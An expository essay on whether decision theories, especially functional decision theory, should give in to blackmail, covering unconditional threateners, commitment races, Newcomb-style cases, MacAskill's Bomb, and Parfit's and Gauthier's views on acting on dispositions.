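Suppose a target will meet one threatener, who demands D and can do him harm H. A share *r* of threateners are unconditional. The rest predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay. Someone who would pay gets a threat from whichever threatener he meets, so he always loses D. Someone who would refuse gets a threat only if he meets an unconditional threatener, so he loses *r*H on average. Refusing is the better policy when

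*r* < D/H

With D at $1,000 and H at $1,000,000, as in Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is better only if fewer than one threatener in a thousand is unconditional. For Bob, who could lose $10,000, the limit is one in ten. Above these limits, an FDT agent pays every threatener, including the predictors who would not have threatened an agent that refuses to pay.

He would do even better if he could tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart and pay only the unconditional ones. If one blackmailer in 2,000 is unconditional, refusing everyone costs him $500 on average, paying everyone costs $1,000, and paying only the unconditional ones costs 50 cents.

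He needs evidence beyond the letter that its sender is unconditional, such as a record of the sender harming people whom everyone knew would refuse. A perfect predictor never writes to someone who would refuse, so a refuser who gets a letter can infer that its sender is unconditional and that paying would save him $999,000. But if he would pay whenever he drew this inference, he would be someone who pays when he gets a letter, and the predictors would write to him as well.

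Predictors have a reason to fake such evidence. If a share *m* of them can pass for unconditional blackmailers, paying only those who look unconditional costs D × (*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*) on average. With one unconditional blackmailer in 2,000, this is still cheaper than refusing everyone if *m* is below a limit of slightly less than half.

### Becoming unconditional for profit

If targets pay unconditional threateners and refuse everyone else, a predictor who earns nothing can start earning D by committing to ignore her forecasts. Once enough predictors have done this, targets again pay everyone.

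FDT's defenders on LessWrong answer that an agent should consider how the threatener came to threaten unconditionally. They say he should pay someone who would have made the threat anyway, but refuse someone who committed herself to it because she expected people to pay. It doesn't matter whether she predicted his response in particular or only how people respond in general. Sending an employee who has no authority to negotiate doesn't help her either, because she decided to send the employee.

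If every target followed this rule, and threateners knew it, nobody would profit from becoming unconditional. But to follow it, a target has to know the threatener's history, which she has every reason to hide. His policy may also have no effect on whether she threatens him. Suppose Alice can threaten 100 people in Bob's position, of whom 60 would pay. Threatening all of them brings in $60,000, and pressing the button on the 40 who refuse costs her $20,000. Perfect forecasts would save her that $20,000, or $200 for each person she could threaten. If forecasts cost more than that, she threatens everyone without them.

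Because people pay, Alice now makes threats whether or not she expects her target to refuse, so the 40 refusers can't stop her by refusing. An FDT agent in this group should refuse only if enough of the others reason as he does.

### Who commits first

Alice could also copy the defenders' rule and press her button even against people who became refusers to deter her. She and Bob would then each treat the other's commitment as a bluff to ignore, and each would want to have committed first.

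Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, studied games in which players commit one after another. A player can commit unconditionally to a single action, or conditionally, by fixing a response to each action later players might take. Harrenstein et al. call a set of commitments an "extortion" if each commitment is the player's best option, given what earlier players have committed to and how later ones will respond. Their term is broader than extortion as defined here, since it covers promises as well as threats.

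In one of their games, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays left, which is better for him whatever Row does. Row therefore plays top, and each gets 2. But suppose Column first commits to playing right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row can now get 0 from top or 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Column gets 3. Column never has to carry out the threat, which would have reduced his payoff by 2.

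If Row commits first instead, he gets at most 2. He would like Column to play right while he plays bottom, but Column gets at least 2 by playing left, whatever Row has threatened, and only 1 by playing right. So both players do better by committing first than by committing second. Row gets 2 rather than 1, and Column gets 3 rather than 2.

Harrenstein and colleagues prove that this holds generally. In a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. Committing first can be worse when commitments are unconditional. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits first to "rock" loses to "paper". Committing first can also be worse when there are three players. In their example, two allies have identical interests and the third player has different ones. If one particular ally commits first, the third player can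 hold both allies to a payoff of 1. If that ally commits last and the other ally commits first, both allies get 2.

Alice and Bob's case has only two players, so each would like to go first.

| Who commits | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice first, to pressing unless he pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob first, to never paying | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, before learning of the other's commitment | $9,500 | $0 |

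Harrenstein and his co-authors take the order in which players commit as given. They need some order because conditional commitments can contradict each other. If Row commits to playing top when Column plays left and bottom otherwise, while Column commits to playing right when Row plays top and left otherwise, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments, so one of them has to break his.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when nobody has fixed the order in which agents commit. He describes agents who choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how their situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Such agents gain by committing before the others do. The order depends on what each agent knows when it chooses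 rather than on clock time, because agents learn about each other at their own pace and adapt to the commitments they know about when they choose. Bob could therefore lose the race by learning of Alice's commitment before choosing his own policy, even if he chose years before she did.

Agents in such a race would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while still ignorant. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that commit early to resisting and punishing bullying. Their theories of fair bargaining differ slightly, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war when they meet. He isn't certain the problem is serious. But he says that he once resolved to choose by policy and disregard what he learned later, much as an FDT agent does, and that he is glad he couldn't really commit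 to it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent could resist this pressure by committing before it simulates the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

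### Why FDT doesn't settle the order

In Mechanical Blackmail, Alice's choice to blackmail Bob depends on whether he would pay, so Bob refuses if he follows FDT. If she had committed to the threat without considering how he would respond, and he knew this, he would treat her commitment as fixed and pay.

The difficulty comes when Alice and Bob can each predict the other. If they do this by simulating each other, neither simulation can finish, because each contains the other. At least one of them must then commit with incomplete information. Two outcomes are stable: Alice commits and Bob pays, or Bob commits to refusing and Alice leaves him alone. An FDT agent and his opponent each prefer the outcome in which the other gives in.

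The stakes may favour Alice. If they clash, she loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000. She gains on average by standing firm if the chance that he will pay is more than one third. He gains on average by standing firm only if the chance that she is committed is less than one tenth. But targets could refuse as a group, which would make threats less profitable. A LessWrong contributor who regards the problem as roughly symmetrical says such cooperation might tip it against threats, but thinks other factors could tip it the other way.

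### Giving in some of the time

Bob could pay with a probability just below Alice's break-even point, rather than always or never paying, as a responder in the Ultimatum Game can reject low offers at random. Alice breaks even if he pays one time in three. If he pays 33 per cent of the time, she gets $1,000 with a probability of 0.33 and spends $500 with a probability of 0.67, for an average loss of $5. If she can predict this, she doesn't threaten him.

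If she threatens him anyway, he loses 0.33 × $1,000 + 0.67 × $10,000 = $7,030 on average. That is less than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing, but he still has a 67% chance of losing the full $10,000. The same policy works much better in Mechanical Blackmail, where carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000.

| | Alice and Bob | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener breaks even if target pays with probability | 33.3% | 99.9001% |
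| Target pays with probability | 33% | 99.9% |
| Threatener's average result | −$5 | −$1 |
| Target's average loss if threatened | $7,030 | $1,999 |

Suppose again that a share *r* of threateners are unconditional and the rest predict perfectly. If the target pays with a probability just below the break-even point, and carrying out the threat costs the threatener E, his policy is better than always paying when

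*r* < (D + E)/(H + E)

This raises the limit from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent for Bob, and from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent in Mechanical Blackmail. A target can therefore deter predictors while losing little to unconditional threateners only when the threat would hurt the threatener nearly as much as it hurts the target.

Bob also has to know what carrying out the threat would cost Alice. If pressing the button actually costs her $100, she breaks even when Bob pays about 9 per cent of the time, and she makes $263 on average if he pays 33 per cent of the time. She therefore gains by exaggerating this cost. And if pressing the button once would frighten someone else into paying her $1,000, she profits even when Bob refuses, so no probability of his paying will deter her.

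People on LessWrong disagree about whether this policy also deals with agents who never adapt. One critic argues that if FDT agents give way to a boulder because it can't respond to them, other agents will gain by making themselves look like boulders, or by never modelling anyone. Another imagines a rock with "$9" painted on it playing the Ultimatum Game. If its partner reasons that $1 is better than nothing, the rock gets $9 and does better than any clever agent. The reply is that if the partner accepts $1 only about 55 per cent of the time, the rock gets slightly less than $5 on average, so nobody gains by imitating it.

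This reply works against people who decide whether to become rocks by looking at how well rocks do, but it doesn't help against a rock that was always there. Against that kind of rock, the partner turns down a dollar 45 per cent of the time and gets nothing in return, and someone in Bob's position would usually lose everything he had.

### Punishing people for following FDT

Some threateners might respond to an agent's use of FDT itself. In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because it could behave like one. But he makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular decision algorithms and will accept losses to do so.

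A LessWrong commenter claims to be such an opponent. He says that one of his goals is to make followers of FDT look stupid, and that he blackmails them. He wins if they pay, and if they refuse, they suffer the harm and he takes this as proof that FDT is a bad theory. Suppose pressing a button like Alice's costs him $500, but he values embarrassing an FDT agent at $600. He gains $100 by pressing it even if he gets no money, so a policy of refusing can't deter him. If he would take $1,000 to leave an FDT agent alone, she should pay him, although he would never have threatened her if she had followed CDT.

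Another commenter replied that FDT agents would ignore the first commenter if he had changed his goals to extract payment, because refusing makes that change unprofitable. But if he values their embarrassment for its own sake, paying him is an ordinary trade with someone who has unpleasant tastes. The first commenter answered that he punishes people for adopting FDT, whatever it then tells them to do. The second commenter questioned who counts as a follower of FDT, asking whether the first would punish a program that always runs FDT but also contains CDT instructions it never uses.

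How much this matters depends on how common punishers are. Suppose an FDT agent pays $1,000 to each punisher she meets, and a CDT agent pays $1,000 to each blackmailer who predicts perfectly. Ignoring everything else, the FDT agent loses more money than the CDT agent only if punishers are more common than those blackmailers. Punishers have to pay to carry out their punishments, whereas blackmailers who predict well make a profit.

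### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, gives a case without threats in which FDT agents do badly. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A demon has tried to detect what the agent would do *in the original Newcomb's problem*. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks he would take both boxes there, and nothing if she thinks he would take only one.

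Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and an FDT agent does. But if the demon predicts correctly, the FDT agent gets $1,000 because he would take one box in the original Newcomb problem, while a CDT agent, who would take both, gets $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does well in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair in this sense, because the demon responds to what the agent would do in a different dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem. He describes Newcomb's predictor as rewarding people disposed to take one box, and the demon as rewarding people disposed to take two. He argues that we can't say which of them we are more likely to meet without knowing more about the world.

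In Newcomb's problem, though, an agent can get the million by being someone who takes one box in that very problem, whereas no choice he might make in Newcomb's Revenge would get him the million.

But whether a problem is fair also depends on where one dilemma ends and the next begins. Suppose everyone faces both Newcomb's problem and the Revenge, and a single perfect forecast of their choice in the first determines what is in the boxes in both. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the Revenge. Someone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 and then $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more in total. If we treat this as one long dilemma, it is fair, and an FDT agent who chooses a policy for all of it takes both boxes throughout. She does as well as a CDT agent if she knows about the Revenge in advance, but worse if it comes as a surprise.

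Fairness is a reasonable condition for comparing decision theories, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether following FDT will get him exploited, because the people he meets needn't be fair. He needs to know how often they respond to his behaviour rather than to something else.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that Newcomb's problem is the more common case, since people often decide whether to trust someone by judging his character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that this may depend on an oversimplified view of what people want. People also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, which can give them reason to cooperate without FDT. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also doubts that Newcomb's problem is common in everyday life. He argues that most supposed examples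 fail once we account for what the agent already knows.

### A seller who profits from CDT agents

One can invent an enemy for any theory, so Oesterheld and Conitzer set a stricter test. They ask whether an agent would *voluntarily* lose money to someone when he could have walked away and lost nothing. The commenter's victims don't have that option. An FDT agent passes the test in Newcomb's Revenge, where he leaves with $1,000, but a CDT agent fails it in a case called Adversarial Offer.

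A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and both of them know this. Whichever box he buys, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains the $3, so her average profit is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer loses 25 cents on average, and would do better to buy nothing. But a CDT agent reasons that he can't affect what she did yesterday. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money if she didn't predict that he would buy it, which has a probability of *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box, the probability is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two figures add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. He therefore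 expects to gain at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

from one of the boxes, and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty and wishes he had bought the other one. An FDT agent sees that the prediction depends on his choice, so he buys nothing.

The seller can profit even if she is right only 55 per cent of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller makes 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, so people may well be predictable enough.

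They turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose 25 cents by doing so. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Defenders of CDT can reply that the buyer should toss a coin, which would make his choice unpredictable and earn him 50 cents on average. But the seller could empty the boxes whenever she saw him toss a coin. A buyer who chose a policy on Monday by its causal effects would turn down both offers, but he would still lose money if he were offered only the single sale. Another possible change would let the buyer judge each box by the worst of several sets of probabilities. He would then buy nothing, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

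Adversarial Offer is a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since the seller cares only about which box the buyer buys. She also makes money from it, so she has reason to look for CDT agents, whereas the commenter pays to embarrass FDT agents. But threateners can profit from FDT agents too. If enough of them threaten unconditionally, they can make FDT agents pay without caring which theory their victims follow.

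### Which agents spread

Topper tried to determine whether FDT is advantageous by simulating populations in which successful agents multiply. In his main model, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before playing, each agent gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent.

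In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points a game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After each generation, Topper copied 1 per cent of the agents, favouring high scorers, removed 1 per cent, favouring low scorers, and assigned a random type to 0.1 per cent. FDT agents took over the population, even when defectors began with a large majority. When defectors began with that majority and there were no random changes, they kept it.

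The result depends on how well the agents can recognise each other. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win when it was right about 65 per cent of the time. In a second model, based on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, FDT agents took over quickly against a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. With randomly chosen payoffs and accuracy, they took over in three of six runs.

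Topper's third game is a contest to guess two thirds of the average guess, so none of his models includes a threatener. FDT agents do well in them partly because other agents can recognise them, which would also help anyone who wanted to punish them. In the first generation of the prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents lead by 0.7 points a game, and a punisher who lowered their score by more than that on average would wipe out the lead. But under Topper's rules, punishers who gave up points to do this would score badly and tend to die out. DiGiovanni points out more generally that even if FDT maximises expected utility as FDT calculates it, its followers needn't be the ones who gain resources and spread.

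Adding threateners could produce either result. With Alice's figures, people who refuse do better than people who pay as long as fewer than one in ten threateners are unconditional. Above that share, people who pay do better and so become more common. Threatening everyone is profitable once more than a third of targets would pay, so a population that started with many unconditional threateners and many people who pay could keep both.

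## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

A policy of refusing blackmail can benefit people on average and still ruin the few whom a predictor misjudges. Such a person has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer will carry it out if he refuses, yet refusing may still be the rational choice under FDT. FDT's critics can agree that it is useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, but they deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the threat has been made.

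### A dollar against ruin

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1 once. She is extremely reliable at predicting how people respond, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might hear from her. You are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. His argument has four steps:

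1. The threat has already arrived, and nothing you do now can change that.
2. Paying costs $1.
3. Refusing brings ruin.
4. A rational agent who knows what each of her options would bring takes the better outcome.

FDT's defenders can accept the first three steps, as long as "change" means "cause to change". They reject the fourth, because they think a rational agent also considers whether she would have been threatened if she were someone who refuses. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since escaping the blackmail altogether "isn't on the table".

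Schwarz's case works only if the blackmailer is a very good predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when she is right more than 99.9999 per cent of the time. But this doesn't answer the objection, because Schwarz can stipulate that she is as reliable as he likes.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also doubts that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT agents may do better if we also count people who never got a letter. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison matters to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but he doesn't think it tells the person holding the letter what to do.

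The engineer could also make a CDT agent refuse blackmail by giving him a strong sense of pride. If he would rather lose $1,000,000 than submit, refusing is rational under CDT, and a blackmailer who can see this will leave him alone. But his pride doesn't depend on how well she predicts, so he would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens unconditionally, whereas an FDT agent would pay.

### MacAskill's bomb

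The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would take. If she predicted you would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, she put nothing in it. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

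CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the bomb, because if his procedure had returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and the box would have been empty. MacAskill objects that this breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He says that a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well if someone replies that nobody is ever completely certain.

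Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* rewrites the bomb case to rule out an option that an FDT agent might seem to have, which is to take the left box unless he sees a bomb in it. The predictor now forecasts what you would do *on seeing the bomb*, so anyone who would avoid it will find it there.

If you value your life at $1,000,000, a policy of taking the left box costs you a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, and a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. Taking the left box is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But if the predictor were wrong more than about once in 10,000 cases, an FDT agent who values his life at $1,000,000 would take the right box.

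Guaranteed Payoffs also applies when the stakes are lower. A selfish hitchhiker who has reached town knows that keeping his $1,000 will leave him richer, so the principle requires him to break his promise. It also requires an agent who sees two full boxes in Newcomb's problem to take both. Anyone who thinks the selfish hitchhiker should pay the driver must therefore reject the principle. Bomb is still a harder case for FDT, because the agent gives up his life to follow a policy that would normally have saved him $100.

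### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares replied to a similar objection in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His correspondent suggested that in XOR Blackmail the best strategy is never to pay when judged from the start, but to pay when judged after the letter arrives. Soares answered that an agent whose behaviour follows fixed rules will only ever do one thing, so all her other options are strictly impossible. Any agent who compares options therefore has to reason about impossible situations. In his view, the point of deciding is to make sure that the bad outcomes are among the impossible ones.

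He illustrates this with an agent who can take either $1 or $100. She believes that she takes the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, which would leave her with a $1,000 hospital bill. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that she will lose $900 overall. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the description of the case was false. Whether a description of an agent's situation can be true therefore depends partly on how she decides.

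The same reasoning applies to Mechanical Blackmail if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. To decide whether to start her program, she has to imagine her target holding the letter. If he would refuse, predicting that he would pay would contradict her perfect accuracy, so she doesn't start it. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". If he would pay, there is no contradiction, so she starts the program and he receives the letter.

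This argument is strongest when the blackmailer never errs, because a refuser then never receives a letter. If she can make mistakes, a refuser can receive a letter and suffer the harm without contradiction, though his policy makes that outcome rarer.

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares says that XOR Blackmail still works with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and probably even 51 per cent if termites cost enough. But an FDT agent refuses there because paying has no effect on termites, however poor the predictor is. Accuracy does matter when there is a threat. In Mechanical Blackmail, an FDT agent pays a blackmailer who is right only 99 per cent of the time.

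The correspondent also objected that someone who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares replied that anyone who can bind herself should commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in her future, and that CDT agents should agree in principle. He says he has made this commitment himself, and adds that some people may lack the willpower to keep it, just as some may lack the will to follow the correct moral theory. Schwarz and MacAskill could accept this as advice about what sort of person to become.

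### Judging a policy by all its cases

The person in Schwarz's example received the letter because the blackmailer made a mistake, so he can't defend his refusal by saying that a policy of refusing makes his situation impossible. He has to say that refusing is the right policy across all the cases it covers, and that this is one of the rare cases where it leaves him worse off.

A 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, defends this view by turning Bomb into a ransomware attack. The predictor becomes a criminal who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Paying corresponds to taking the right box, and refusing corresponds to taking the left box with the bomb in it. The essay also gives the criminal something to lose if the company refuses, since she will have wasted her effort and may attract the police. She therefore attacks only companies that she expects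 to pay. A company that would refuse is almost always safe, and the essay describes its loss in the exceptional case as "the price of a policy".

The essay responded to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had used Bomb against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In later comments, Bentham's Bulldog argued that a decision theory has to give the right answer in every case, so one wrong answer disproves it, however rare the case. A reader called this a judgement call, since one could equally say that CDT fails in all the other cases, where its followers pay and FDT agents don't.

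Unlike Bomb, the ransomware version explains why the predictor spares people who would refuse. But it may seem more convincing than it should, because most companies expect further attacks. Refusing can discourage other criminals, which gives even a CDT agent a reason not to pay. If there will be no further attacks and nobody will hear of the refusal, the company is in the same position as Schwarz's victim. As with other threats, refusing is the better policy only if the criminal rarely attacks refusers by mistake.

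It is also unclear which cases a policy governs. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, so he accepts a miserable life because of a decision his father made before he was born.

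### Parfit's coconut

Philosophers were arguing about whether acting on a useful disposition is rational long before anyone proposed FDT. David Gauthier held that if having a disposition is in your interest, acting on it is rational even when the act itself is bad for you. He used this to argue that keeping agreements is rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that the same principle would make it rational to die for a coconut.

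In Parfit's example, you and I are alone on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You have made yourself into someone who always carries out threats, and you plan to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. I can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which I manage to do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

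Gauthier at first accepted that I should ignore the threat, because I had good reason to think that the disposition to ignore threats would benefit me when I acquired it. He later held that I need not stick to a disposition once I know that acquiring it has made my life worse. Parfit then changed the example so that the disposition had already saved my life once. It has therefore done me more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view I should let you kill us both. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed and I will soon be free, so death would be a real loss.

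Gauthier could avoid this by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still in one's interest. But then he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps me when I make an agreement, but may be only a burden when the time comes to keep it. The hitchhiker in Parfit's desert case is in this position once he gets home.

FDT faces the same difficulty. Under FDT, the hitchhiker should pay because his reliability got him out of the desert, and I should keep the coconut if you very rarely threaten people who ignore threats. An FDT agent could try a more flexible policy, such as giving in once rescuers have arrived. You might take advantage of the exception, but I would lose only a coconut. Parfit considers a similar reply on Gauthier's behalf and rules it out by assuming that no qualified disposition would have protected me equally well. On that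 assumption, an FDT agent may have to die too.

Another of Parfit's objections applies more to Gauthier's view than to FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, because the act results from a disposition that benefits him. FDT doesn't imply this, since the robber is already convinced and would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned.

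Gauthier also applied his view to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if adopting a policy of retaliating is rational, we can't consistently call the retaliation irrational. David Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. He argues that a disposition protects the person who has it, and that any harmful acts it leads to are unwelcome side effects. We can be glad that someone has the disposition and still think the acts irrational.

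A defender of FDT could answer that the disposition and the act are harder to separate when the other party is a predictor. If I would give in at the last moment and hand over the coconut, a good predictor would have foreseen it, and I would never have had the protection. But Parfit can accept that I can't have the protection without being someone who would refuse. He denies only that this makes the refusal rational.

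He also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's argument that the self-interest theory implies we should believe Gauthier's theory instead, because believing it would be better for us. Kagan replied that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. Similarly, CDT may imply that its followers should turn themselves into FDT agents, but this doesn't show that FDT is correct.

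### Gauthier on keeping one's word

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives a more careful account. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, helping would only leave him worse off. If he will do whatever is best for him at that point, he can't sincerely promise to help. The neighbour can tell, so each harvests alone.

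Gauthier concludes that the farmer deliberates in the wrong way. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting what it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better for the agent at the time. This is close to FDT, though Gauthier relies on sincerity where FDT relies on subjunctive dependence.

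He thinks it is rational to keep an assurance only if you expect to end up better off than if you had never given it. The farmer should help his neighbour, because without the assurance he would have had to harvest alone. If you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100 as long as the thing is worth more than that to you. By the same test, the hitchhiker should pay the driver.

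If we extend this test to threats, it favours giving in. Someone who resolved to refuse blackmail but received a letter anyway will end up worse off if he keeps his resolution than if he had never made it. He should therefore pay Schwarz's dollar. For the same reason, a blackmailer whose threat has failed should back down, although in 1984 Gauthier had defended carrying out a threat after deterrence failed.

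This would suit anyone who thinks that we should pay both the driver and the blackmailer. But a good predictor would foresee that the target would abandon his resolution, so she would threaten him.

### Calling it a commitment instead

Bentham's Bulldog draws a distinction like Parfit's. He grants that people who would refuse a predictor's demand for $100 are better off, because she doesn't blackmail them, but he thinks that someone she has already blackmailed should pay. He also imagines a predictor who has put everyone to sleep and will wake you only if she forecasts, with 99.9 per cent accuracy, that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. According to FDT, you should cut it off, even though you have already been awake for thirty years.

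This case is much like the hitchhiker's problem, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of paying a fare, and nobody benefits from the loss of the leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be thinking about what he owes the driver rather than about self-interest.

Schmied tries to settle the dispute without calling refusal rational. He points out that everyone would bind themselves in advance to refuse a predictor's blackmail if they could. He therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who keeps this commitment acts like an FDT agent but can admit that refusing is irrational once the letter arrives. Schmied considers it an open empirical question whether a person could keep such a commitment when faced with a bomb.

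A CDT agent would have no reason to extend the commitment to a predictor who, like the researcher in Retro Blackmail, had studied her before she made it. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet modelled them closely enough.

One of Schmied's readers compared his proposal to the difference between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results. The reader thought that the best procedure to adopt doesn't always choose the rational act. Schmied disagreed. He thinks FDT's proponents are right that the apparently irrational act is correct but haven't explained why.

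*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT's recommendations directly. It argues that people who invent cases against the theory would never hold another way of making decisions to the same standard. It sets aside Bentham's Bulldog's other main objection, that FDT doesn't say enough to recommend anything.

### Whose procedure did the blackmailer model?

Under FDT, a target should refuse because the blackmailer's forecast depends on the target's decision procedure. To apply this reasoning, we need to know when her model of him counts as running that procedure, and MacAskill argues that there may be no answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function in different notation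 if the foreign sign marks positive numbers, and nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that a predictor's model will rarely be an exact copy of the person being predicted. Applying FDT then requires working out what the model would have returned if the person's decision procedure had returned something else, although it is mathematically impossible for the procedure to do so. FDT can't simply use the correlation between the model and the procedure, because it is supposed to ignore correlations that don't come from a shared function.

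Schwarz has a related worry about impossible suppositions. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction. If an FDT agent will in fact refuse, then by that standard supposing that FDT tells him to pay implies both that the letter comes and that it doesn't.

These problems matter for extortion because a blackmailer can predict her target's behavior in many ways. She might simulate him in detail, look at what he has paid in the past, or rely on how people from his country usually behave. MacAskill argues that most real predictions are of the last two kinds, and that in those cases FDT gives the same advice as CDT. He also objects that if we gradually turned a crude indicator into a detailed simulation, FDT's advice would have to change suddenly at some arbitrary point.

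Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is right 99.99 per cent of the time and her target has received a letter. The table shows how much depends on how he classifies her forecast.

| Her forecast | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on his procedure | $999.90 on average | $100 on average | Refuse |
| Only correlates with his choice | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

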